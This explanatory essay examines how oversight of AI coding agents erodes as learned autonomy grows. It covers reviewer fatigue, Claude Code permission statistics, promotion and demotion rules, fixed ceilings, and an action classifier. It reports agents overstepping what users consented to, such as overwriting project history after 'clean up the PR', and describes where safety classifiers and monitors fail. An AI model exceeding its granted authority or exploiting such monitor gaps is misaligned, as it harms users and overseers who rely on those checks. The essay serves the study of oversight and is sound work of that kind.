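Suppose the assistant takes 1,000 actions a month, 20 of them harmful. In the first month, the statistician reviews all 1,000 and catches half of the harmful ones. In the second, the assistant asks her to review half of its actions, chosen without regard to risk, and she catches 40% of the harmful ones it shows her. In the third, it asks her to review a quarter, and she catches 30% of the harmful ones it shows her.

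| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions she reviews | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Harmful actions among them | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Share of those she catches | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Errors seen | 10 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Errors seen per action taken | 1% | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Errors seen per action reviewed | 1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Harmful actions nobody sees | 10 | 16 | 18.5 |

The true error rate stays at 2%, but errors seen per action fall from 1% to 0.15%. This makes the assistant look almost seven times as reliable, while the number of unseen harmful actions rises from 10 to 18.5.

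Errors per reviewed action is a better measure, but it still falls from 1% to 0.6%. It corrects for her reviewing less, but not for her reviewing less carefully. To correct for both, the software would also have to divide by her catch rate. In the third month, 0.6% divided by 30% gives the correct rate, 2%. An ordinary log doesn't contain the catch rate, because a harmful action she missed looks the same as a good one she approved.

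Rules for widening autonomy can easily fail to prevent this. If she refuses only the errors she catches, she approves 99% of proposals in the first month and 99.4% in the third. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one practitioner's suggestion that an assistant should get more freedom with a type of action once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for controlling what agents may see and do, promotes an agent when a trust score similar to the Beta estimate passes a threshold such as 98%. Her first month's answers would give a Beta estimate of 98.9%, enough for promotion at that threshold. If she had caught every harmful action, the estimate would have been 97.9%, and the assistant would have had to keep asking for approval.

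The table assumes that the assistant asks about actions chosen at random. If it could instead pick out a riskier quarter of the actions, containing half of the harmful ones, she would see three errors in the third month, and errors per reviewed action would rise slightly, to 1.2%. That would slow the loop, but 17 harmful actions would still go unnoticed.

### Why she catches less

Habituation is one reason the catch rate falls. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people who stop doing a job lose track of its details and eventually lose the skill to judge it. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

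The user may not notice the decline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed faults that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed them.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the loop could affect the model itself, because developers often train models on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, and developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Errors would then be harder to catch even for someone paying full attention. The argument is based largely on research into other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't measure the loop in a working system.

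### When the loop stops

The loop can stop if errors come to light without her review, for example through crashes or customers' complaints. If a share *s* of the errors she misses comes to light this way, then

errors known = errors seen + *s* × (20 − errors seen)

With *s* at 25%, the software would record 12.5 errors in the first month, 8 in the second and about 6 in the third. The number still falls, but can't go below 5 a month, or 0.5% of actions, even if she reviews nothing. A rule that lets the assistant ask less only when the recorded error rate is below 0.5% would therefore stop the loop, but a 1% limit would not, because the rate falls to 0.8% in the second month. *s* is probably much lower for a wrongly removed booking than for a crash, and a complaint can't affect the estimate until it arrives.

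It also stops if checking can't fall below a set minimum and the checks stay as thorough, as when a database engineer does random audits. Correcting for the share of errors that checks catch would also work, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring that share by planting known errors in the agent's output.

The assistant may also have improved. In the third month the statistician sees 1.5 errors on average, the same number she would see if harmful actions had fallen from 20 to 12 and she still caught half of those she reviewed. No one can tell from her reviews alone whether the assistant has improved or she has become less attentive.

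The loop can run without leading to over-trust. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a question counts as a loss of 1, a bad chart as 4 and a bad change to customer records as 100. If all 1,000 actions were chart changes, her monthly loss would fall from 1,040 (1,000 questions plus 10 bad charts) to 324. If they were all changes to customer records, it would rise from 2,000 to 2,100. Going back to reviewing everything would raise it to 2,400 if she still caught only 30% of the harmful changes. On the website, she would need a better check, because more prompts of the same kind would add more to her loss than they prevented.

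### Autonomy in everyday use

The most direct field evidence comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

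These figures group accounts by amount of use, so they don't necessarily show the same people changing over time. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who used the product that often may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also points out that the product asked for approval of every action by default, so some people may simply have been changing the settings to suit their preferences.

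As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had also created a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter, such as Python, to run any program. Allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing any command, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere.

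Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users who had given the agent nearly unlimited permission to run commands is either 48% or about 24%. Anthropic puts the growth at roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

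Some of these people were probably working in a sandbox, where broad permissions can be reasonable. But a standing rule stays in force until somebody removes it, even if the work changes. Claude Code's newer automatic mode ignores rules broad enough to allow any program, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Drift or monitoring

These figures could mean that users gradually grant more autonomy as they stop paying attention. Anthropic favours another explanation, that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

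The main evidence that people were monitoring the agent is that they interrupted it more as they gained experience and when tasks were more complex. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that disagreeing less as work gets more complex is a sign of acquiescence, and here the opposite happened. Some developers also say they want to supervise this way. In a survey of 21 experienced users by Shukla and colleagues, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

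Interruptions could rise without users catching more errors. Users who have turned off permission prompts can no longer refuse a step, so they have to interrupt instead. A turn may also contain more actions when the agent doesn't stop for approval, so interruptions can rise per turn while falling per action. If users interrupt 5% of 10-action turns, that is one interruption per 200 actions, whereas 9% of 30-action turns is one per 333. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

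Many interruptions weren't about mistakes, either. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step herself.

Users who watch only the results can also miss what the agent did along the way. Wu and colleagues, who surveyed developers about action approvals, point out that an action's effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent could read a file of passwords and still produce a good booking page.

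Some evidence suggests that more autonomy was justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which is the opposite of over-trust. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company's staff aren't typical users. A higher success rate also doesn't show how much harm the remaining failures do.

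People may also stop checking because it takes too much effort, even if they don't trust the assistant. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* describes a survey by Sonar, a code-review company. Of the developers surveyed, 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it to their project. Thirty-eight percent said reviewing it took more effort than reviewing colleagues' code. Sonar has a commercial interest in more code review, but the results fit Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

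Drift and monitoring can both occur, in different people or in one person on different projects. The available data show that users change how they oversee agents, but not whether they still catch as many errors. Finding out would require following the same people for months and tracking the errors they missed. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise agents, limited sessions to 40 minutes and suggests longer observation in future work. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so it would be hard to use to track how individuals change.

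Monitoring is most plausible when users can test the software. Checking work such as the statistician's website requires the same expertise as doing it, and Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower or take a different form in such cases.

### A model of trusting and checking

If checking takes time or effort and the assistant seems reliable, each user has a reason to check less. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers respond to this incentive. It uses evolutionary game theory, which describes how strategies spread as people copy the more successful ones.

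In the model, a user and a developer interact over a series of rounds. The developer provides either a safe system, which costs more, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. The user can always use the system without checking it, never use it, or check it every round and stop using it if it is unsafe. Two further strategies start by checking every round and later check only occasionally. One switches after enough safe rounds in a row, and the model defines this reduced checking as trust. The other switches after enough unsafe rounds, and its reduced checking represents distrust.

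These are the average payoffs per round for a common set of values in the paper. There are ten rounds, and using a safe system is worth 4 to each side. Safety lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1, and each check lowers the user's payoff by 0.5. After three safe rounds, the trusting user checks a quarter of the time.

| User's strategy | User, if safe | Developer, if safe | User, if unsafe | Developer, if unsafe |
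|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4 | 3.5 | −0.8 | 3.9 |
| Check every round | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Check until trust builds | 3.76 | 3.5 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Never use | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

While developers act safely, users who never check do best, so other users copy them. But if nobody checks, a developer's payoff is 3.9 for being unsafe and 3.5 for being safe. With these payoffs, if everyone at least tries the system, developers do better by being safe as long as more than about 11% of users check. A small group of checkers therefore protects everyone else, but each of them could do slightly better by leaving the checking to others.

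In simulations of very large populations with the same low penalty, developers became safe when checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When each check reduced the payoff by 0.5, the population cycled between safe and unsafe periods. When the reduction was 1, most users stopped checking, developers then became unsafe, and users stopped using the system. When simulated users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others, systems stayed safe at a reduction of 1 but became unsafe at 2. The threshold therefore depends on how users and developers learn, but in both versions systems became unsafe when checking reduced the payoff enough.

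Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last:

- Developers are unsafe and nobody uses their systems.
- Developers are unsafe but everyone uses their systems anyway, which lasts only if an unsafe system is still worth using and the penalty is less than the cost of safety.
- Developers are safe and everyone uses their systems, which lasts only if the penalty is more than the cost of safety.

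They conclude that regulation alone isn't enough. In their equations, a large enough penalty keeps a widely used system safe without any checking, but it doesn't guarantee that users who start out avoiding the system will adopt it.

Several of the model's assumptions don't fit the statistician's assistant. In the model, checks always reveal whether the system is safe, but the statistician often can't tell. All users have the same skill and face the same costs. Developers choose to be unsafe, whereas the three-month loop can happen without anyone making that choice. Each developer is also either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, so none can behave well for three rounds and then exploit the user's trust. The model therefore leaves out one of the main dangers of learned autonomy, which is that an assistant's good record stops predicting what it does next.

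### From cheap tasks to costly ones

A record of mostly easy tasks can mislead even if the assistant never changes. Suppose 980 of its 1,000 actions are chart changes, of which 1% are bad, and 20 are changes to customer records, of which 10% are bad. Overall, 98.8% of its actions are fine. If the software applies that figure to customer records, it will estimate a failure rate of 1.2% instead of 10%. At the costs used earlier, the 20 record changes cause about 84% of the harm.

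Standing permissions can have the same effect even when the assistant makes no estimate of the user. The statistician might let Python run freely because she uses it to summarize survey answers. If that permission also covers the website, a Python program that deletes reservations can run without an approval prompt.

People seem to extend trust more carefully than a simple average would suggest. In the experiment by Soh and colleagues, trust carried over less to harder tasks than to easier ones. But in practice, people may oversee hard tasks the least. Among agent actions taken through Anthropic's public API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The data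 don't link actions to a user's history, so they can't show whether success on easy tasks led users to oversee hard ones less. Mistakes on complex tasks also aren't always serious.

Software can avoid the false average by keeping a separate record for each type of action. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent can assess potential customers alone but only draft contract terms, even during the same call. But Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, so, as with audits, the highest-stakes actions may be too rare to build a record that justifies wider autonomy. Designers may be tempted to rely on evidence from common, low-stakes actions instead.

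### New projects and changed models

When a user moves to a new project, the assistant's work changes, and so does the user's ability to judge it. Suppose the statistician reviews 1,000 of the assistant's actions in the notebook and 1,000 on the website, and 2% are harmful in each. If she catches half of the harmful actions in the notebook and a tenth on the website, she sees 10 errors in the notebook and two on the website. The assistant appears to make a fifth as many errors on the website, where she knows less, so the loop would widen its autonomy faster there.

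Experience in a related field may not protect users from over-trust. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts also rely too much on AI, especially when they work slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

The assistant can also change while the project stays the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) asks whether an authorization is still valid after a change to the model, its memory, the surrounding software or the phase of the task. Most of these changes can leave the assistant's name and appearance the same, so a user could keep trusting what is effectively a different system.

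An agent's memory can lead it away from what the user wants, even when the agent has little autonomy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 failures as gradual drift, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from its intended role or what the user currently wants. In 43 of the 56, the agent had relatively little autonomy, and the drift mostly came from what it had retained from earlier exchanges. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, began producing racist and abusive replies within 16 hours of its release as it adapted to what users sent it, and an assistant that keeps a profile for months has much longer to drift.

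Users show little sign of becoming more cautious when the model changes. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns (about one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no sharp jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as evidence that better models weren't the only cause. If users had become more cautious after each release, these turns might have got shorter for a while, but such a small fraction of turns can't show what most users did.

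New models are usually better overall, so discarding the whole record after each update would be wasteful, but a new model can still be worse at one type of action. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update has raised the failure rate for record changes from 0.5% to 5%. If a database engineer who catches every error checks the next 40 changes and finds none, that chance falls to 1.7%. If the statistician reviews only a quarter of the 40 and catches 30% of the errors in those, as in the third month of the loop, finding none lowers the chance only to 8.8%.

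## Limits on learned autonomy

The feedback loop occurs because software automatically expands the assistant's autonomy, using evidence that gets worse as autonomy grows. Most proposed limits still use the assistant's record but restrict what a good record allows the assistant to do. A newer approach, now the default in Claude Code, relies mostly on evaluating each action rather than on the record.

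### Promotion skill by skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that an assistant earn autonomy separately for each skill. The assistant starts by only watching. With a person's permission, it moves on to producing isolated drafts that someone reviews in full, then to doing work that takes effect once someone approves it, and finally to acting alone, with people stepping in only for exceptions.

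The software divides the assistant's work on a skill into equal batches and calculates what share of each batch a person corrected. After the first step, which needs only permission, every promotion requires:

- a lower correction rate than three batches earlier
- a correction rate no higher than a fixed limit
- enough outputs above a minimum quality score, if the software has a validated way to score them
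- a recorded authorization from a person

Keeping skills separate prevents an assistant from gaining access to customer records because it has done well with charts. The last condition prevents the software from automatically giving the assistant more autonomy.

But an assistant can meet the first two conditions because its reviewer is tired and misses errors. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes to customer records are bad and the limit for promotion is 3%. The statistician catches five bad changes in the first batch of 100 and three in the fourth. Her correction rate has fallen to 3%, so the assistant qualifies, although it makes as many mistakes as before. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and recommend periodic checks with planted errors. If she finds 6 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is about 30%, so a 3% correction rate implies a real error rate of about 10%. With only 20 planted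 errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere between 12% and 54%, but even 54% would put the error rate at 5.5%, too high for promotion.

Promotion is also slow for rare actions. An assistant that makes 20 record changes a month needs 20 months to complete four batches of 100. Batches of 10 would take two months, but a single correction would move the correction rate by 10 percentage points. If the assistant never needs correcting, its rate can't fall, so it would never be promoted under a literal reading of the first condition.

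The assistant automatically loses a level of autonomy when its correction rate passes a limit or when requests differ too much from its earlier work. But once it acts alone, few people are looking for errors to correct, so the rule also needs corrections from audits or tests.

Other designs rely less on her corrections. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, reruns a fixed set of tests and demotes the agent if, for example, a model upgrade worsens a measure of its work. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, calls for immediate demotion after a critical error or when the team finds that it can't check the work properly. Any team member can trigger the demotion without approval. The statistician would meet the second condition on the first day of work on the website.

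Weber and Taneja's pilot doesn't test any of the rules for promotion and demotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a language model judged quality. Average scores rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the system used material about a professional's methods, fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 after the system switched techniques. This is some evidence that software can detect and repair a drop in quality, provided the judge's scores are accurate.

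### Different thresholds for gaining and losing autonomy

Several of these frameworks make autonomy slower to gain than to lose. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, wrote out such a rule in full and simulated it. At each check, software calculates

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

with each of the three between 0 and 1. Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scores into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. Then:

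- If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last check, authority drops at once to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already lower.
- Otherwise, if readiness has been at least 0.05 above the top of the current level for three checks in a row, authority rises by one level.
- Otherwise, it stays the same.

The levels carry no particular permissions, so these are invented for the booking database. At level 1, the assistant only suggests changes. At level 2, it makes each change after the statistician approves it. At level 3, it adds and edits bookings alone but asks before removing any. With trust at 0.6, stability at 0.7 and risk at 0.3, readiness is 0.30 + 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.45, so the assistant starts at level 2. The software checks once a week:

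| Week | Readiness, sudden drop | Level | Readiness, slow decline | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 2 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.58 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.53 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.48 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.43 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.38 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |

If an assistant's readiness drops suddenly, for example after a faulty model update, it loses two levels of autonomy that week and needs at least six good weeks to regain them. But if readiness falls by 0.05 a week as the website gets more complicated, no single drop is large enough to trigger the rule. By week 9 both assistants have the same score, but the one that declined gradually is still editing bookings on its own.

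Shihab and colleagues found the same pattern in 100 simulated histories. They compared the rule with a symmetric one, which lowers authority by one level after three checks in a row below the current level by a margin. In each history, readiness deteriorated for 20 intervals. These are the average numbers of intervals in which authority was higher than readiness justified:

| How the deterioration arrived | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule |
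|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

Although it was meant to be cautious, the asymmetric rule also began restoring authority sooner after a sudden deterioration, after an average of 10.7 intervals of recovery compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. This measure counts only the first step up, which requires less readiness from a lower level. In the example, the asymmetric rule had gone down to level 1, where a readiness of 0.40 is enough to raise authority. The symmetric rule would have stopped at level 2, where the threshold is 0.55.

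The obvious fix is to keep the immediate cut and add a fallback rule that lowers authority whenever readiness stays too low for the current level of authority. Shihab and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. They also didn't run a real agent, and they took trust, stability and risk as given. In the three-month loop, the statistician sees fewer errors each month, so a trust score based on her reports would rise and neither rule would lower authority.

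The formula is also poorly suited to high-stakes work because a good enough record can outweigh any risk. If trust and stability are perfect, an action with the maximum risk still gets a readiness of 0.6, which is enough for level 3.

### A ceiling that no record can raise

A fixed ceiling prevents that. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, a user's grant of authority sets the largest collection of effects the assistant may ever have under that grant. Software can move the assistant's current authority up and down underneath:

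current authority = whatever the software proposes, minus anything outside the ceiling

Suppose the ceiling on the website lets the assistant add bookings, edit them and mark them as cancelled, but not delete them. Even if the software proposed deletion after 10,000 perfect edits, the assistant couldn't delete anything until a person granted it permission. The argument for this strict limit is that the assistant helps produce its own record through the tests it runs and the outcomes it reports. If a good record could loosen the limit, the assistant would partly control the limit.

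Unlike the earlier rules, the ceiling holds even if every estimate of the user and the assistant is wrong. But the proof depends on a monitor that the assistant can't alter, that checks every action with protected effects, and that never underestimates what an action will do. The last condition is hard to meet, because a monitor that is given only "run cleanup script" can't enforce a ban on deletion unless it also works out, or restricts, what the script does.

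A ceiling also doesn't prevent mistakes in the actions it allows. An assistant that may edit bookings can still move a hundred of them to the wrong day. A designer can limit the damage by allowing a fixed number of record changes, such as 20, each time permission is granted.

The grant also lists the kinds of change that leave it in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the assistant asks for nothing new. A grant might stay in force after a new chart preference is added to the assistant's memory, but not after the addition of a new model, a new tool, or a remembered rule such as "old bookings are safe to remove", because that rule could affect later changes to the database. The work can also enter a new phase while the assistant stays the same, as when the website moves from a test copy of the database to the live one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous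 AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a good record in a sandbox counts as evidence elsewhere only under conditions set out in advance.

This argument is still formal, so nobody can tell from it how often grants would lapse or how many extra prompts users would face. Choosing the ceiling also takes judgement, because a high ceiling protects little and a low one keeps interrupting useful work. The statistician is badly placed to make that judgement for customer records. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the allowed level of autonomy to how much accountability an organization will accept for what the agent does, which suggests that the owner of the booking business should choose the ceiling.

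### Judging the action instead of the record

Claude Code's auto mode doesn't need to predict what a particular user would approve. It launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

The software applies the user's own rules first, then lets the agent read files and edit most project files without a check. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The classifier doesn't read command output either, so if the agent tries to cancel booking 4127, it can't tell whether that number came from the database or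 the agent made it up.

Auto mode ignores very broad standing permissions but keeps narrow ones. By default, its classifier never approves sending private data to an outside destination, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The classifier also blocks changes to a live database's structure and the deletion of stored resources that the agent didn't create, but a clear enough instruction can lift those blocks. For example, "Delete the 14 bookings marked as cancelled" might be clear enough to permit that deletion only, while "Tidy up the old bookings" should not be.

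So auto mode still depends on the user's judgement, though not on her history. If the statistician asks for a ruinous change in precise terms, the classifier may allow it unless someone has added an unconditional ban.

In the study of paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 planted commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943, almost no more than the classifier alone. The classifier's catch rate stayed level through long sessions.

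However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier test used 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic had also used these cases while tuning the system, which may have made the miss rate look lower, although the classifier now runs on a newer model.

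In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it relied on an earlier approval of something similar. A system that counts past approvals makes the same mistake, using months of logs instead of a single session's messages.

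Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session on a ten-point scale. Scores of 7 or higher counted as serious, with 7 being about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

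The company reported these figures about its own product, and flagged sessions aren't a random sample. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 24 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions but only 381 manual ones, including all 24 harmful sessions in each mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 2.4% for auto mode and 6.3% for manual, even though the modes were equally safe. The article doesn't give the flagging rates. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have worked differently. The comparison agrees with the tester study, but it is much weaker evidence.

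Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that no model can make these decisions alone, however capable it becomes, because only the user knows some of the information it needs. They also point out that a judge built from a language model may fail in the same ways as the agent it judges. In support, they report that none of 21 commercial and open-source systems checked actions against the user's intent as of April 2026. Auto mode was already available then and seems to do this, so the count is wrong or at least out of date. The argument about missing information still holds. If the business must keep cancelled bookings for its accountant and nobody has told the assistant, neither the agent nor the classifier can know.

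Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifier can replace careful review. It recommends that people still check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Profiles that users can see and change

Users can't correct an estimate they have never seen. Claude Code lets them see at least the rules behind auto mode, which are written in ordinary sentences. According to Anthropic's documentation, they can print the rules in force, edit their own entries, review recent refusals, and reset all their customizations.

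The software can also draft entries from a user's recent sessions in a project. It reads the commands the agent ran, but not the user's messages, and saves nothing until the user accepts the draft. The user has to accept or discard the whole draft, which encourages the same quick approval as any other prompt. After accepting it, the user can edit individual entries.

The draft the statistician accepts goes into settings that apply to all of her projects. The classifier ignores rules stored in a project's own folder, because otherwise anyone who can change the project's files could give themselves permissions. This precaution is sensible, but it means that a storage service she trusts for survey data could also become trusted on the website. To limit a permission to one project safely, the software would have to store it outside the project and label it with the project's name.

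An expertise profile needs similar controls, but the assistant should handle lowered and raised estimates differently. If the statistician lowers the estimate of her database expertise, the assistant can accept the change. If she raises it, the assistant should treat the new figure as a self-rating, which can justify shorter explanations but not fewer warnings.

Deletion also needs care, because a profile contains reasons for caution as well as reasons for trust. If a user deletes her history but a standing permission based on it survives, the assistant keeps its autonomy and loses the record of what went wrong. Deleting the history should therefore also cancel the permissions based on it. Firm prohibitions belong in a separate written list, where they remain even if the conversation is shortened. In auto mode, for instance, the classifier enforces an instruction such as "don't deploy until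 I've looked" by rereading it from the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost if the software later shortens the conversation to save space.

Keeping a profile for months also creates privacy risks for both the user and other people. The website's log contains customers' names and travel dates, and the notebook's log may contain survey answers. Weber and Taneja warn that an assistant that learns by observing professionals, in coaching or medical sessions for example, also records the other people in the room. They say a company must establish its legal basis and those people's rights before any observation begins. The profile is also sensitive, since an employer could read a list of someone's wrong corrections as a performance review.

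Software can reduce these risks by storing less. To count approvals, it needs the type of action, the project, the date and the answer, but not the customer's name. However, if someone discovers a double booking three weeks later, they may need the full record to trace it. A designer could keep full records for a month or two and only the counts after that, but then no one could explain an older error.

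### Do limits bring back the prompts?

Limits on learned autonomy seem to bring back the constant prompts it was supposed to spare people. If the prompts return, people may switch the checks off entirely. Anthropic reports that one customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks.

How serious this is depends on which actions the limits cover. Suppose the 980 chart changes and 20 changes to customer records in the earlier example all fall in one month. If the assistant asks the statistician about every record change, has her audit 40 other actions chosen at random, and asks her to renew two grants after updates, she makes 62 decisions instead of 1,000. But if new memories suspended separate grants for ten skills each day, she would face another 200 renewals over 20 working days. She would soon approve them without reading, and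 the renewals would no longer protect anyone.

Wang and colleagues accept that people can't keep answering today's prompts, and argue for fewer and better ones. They compare the prompts to browser security warnings, which most people ignored until researchers simplified the wording, showed them less often and made the safe choice automatic. They also found that permissions tend only to grow, and that just two of the 21 systems let anyone narrow an agent's scope again. They haven't tested their proposals on users.

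Software can enforce many limits without prompting the user. When a model changes, the software can reduce the assistant's authority until new tests pass, because this needs nobody's consent. It can also block a prohibited action and let the agent look for another way. Auto mode usually works like this. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, and the agent can usually recover from a wrong block without the user. Auto mode goes back to prompting the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

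For customer records, it may be more useful to consider who should answer. Sending the 20 monthly changes to a database engineer would cause delays and take up the engineer's time. But if 10% of the changes are bad, and each bad one does as much harm as 100 interruptions, the expected harm is equivalent to 200 interruptions a month. If the engineer caught every bad change, the checks would be worthwhile as long as each one was less disruptive than ten interruptions.
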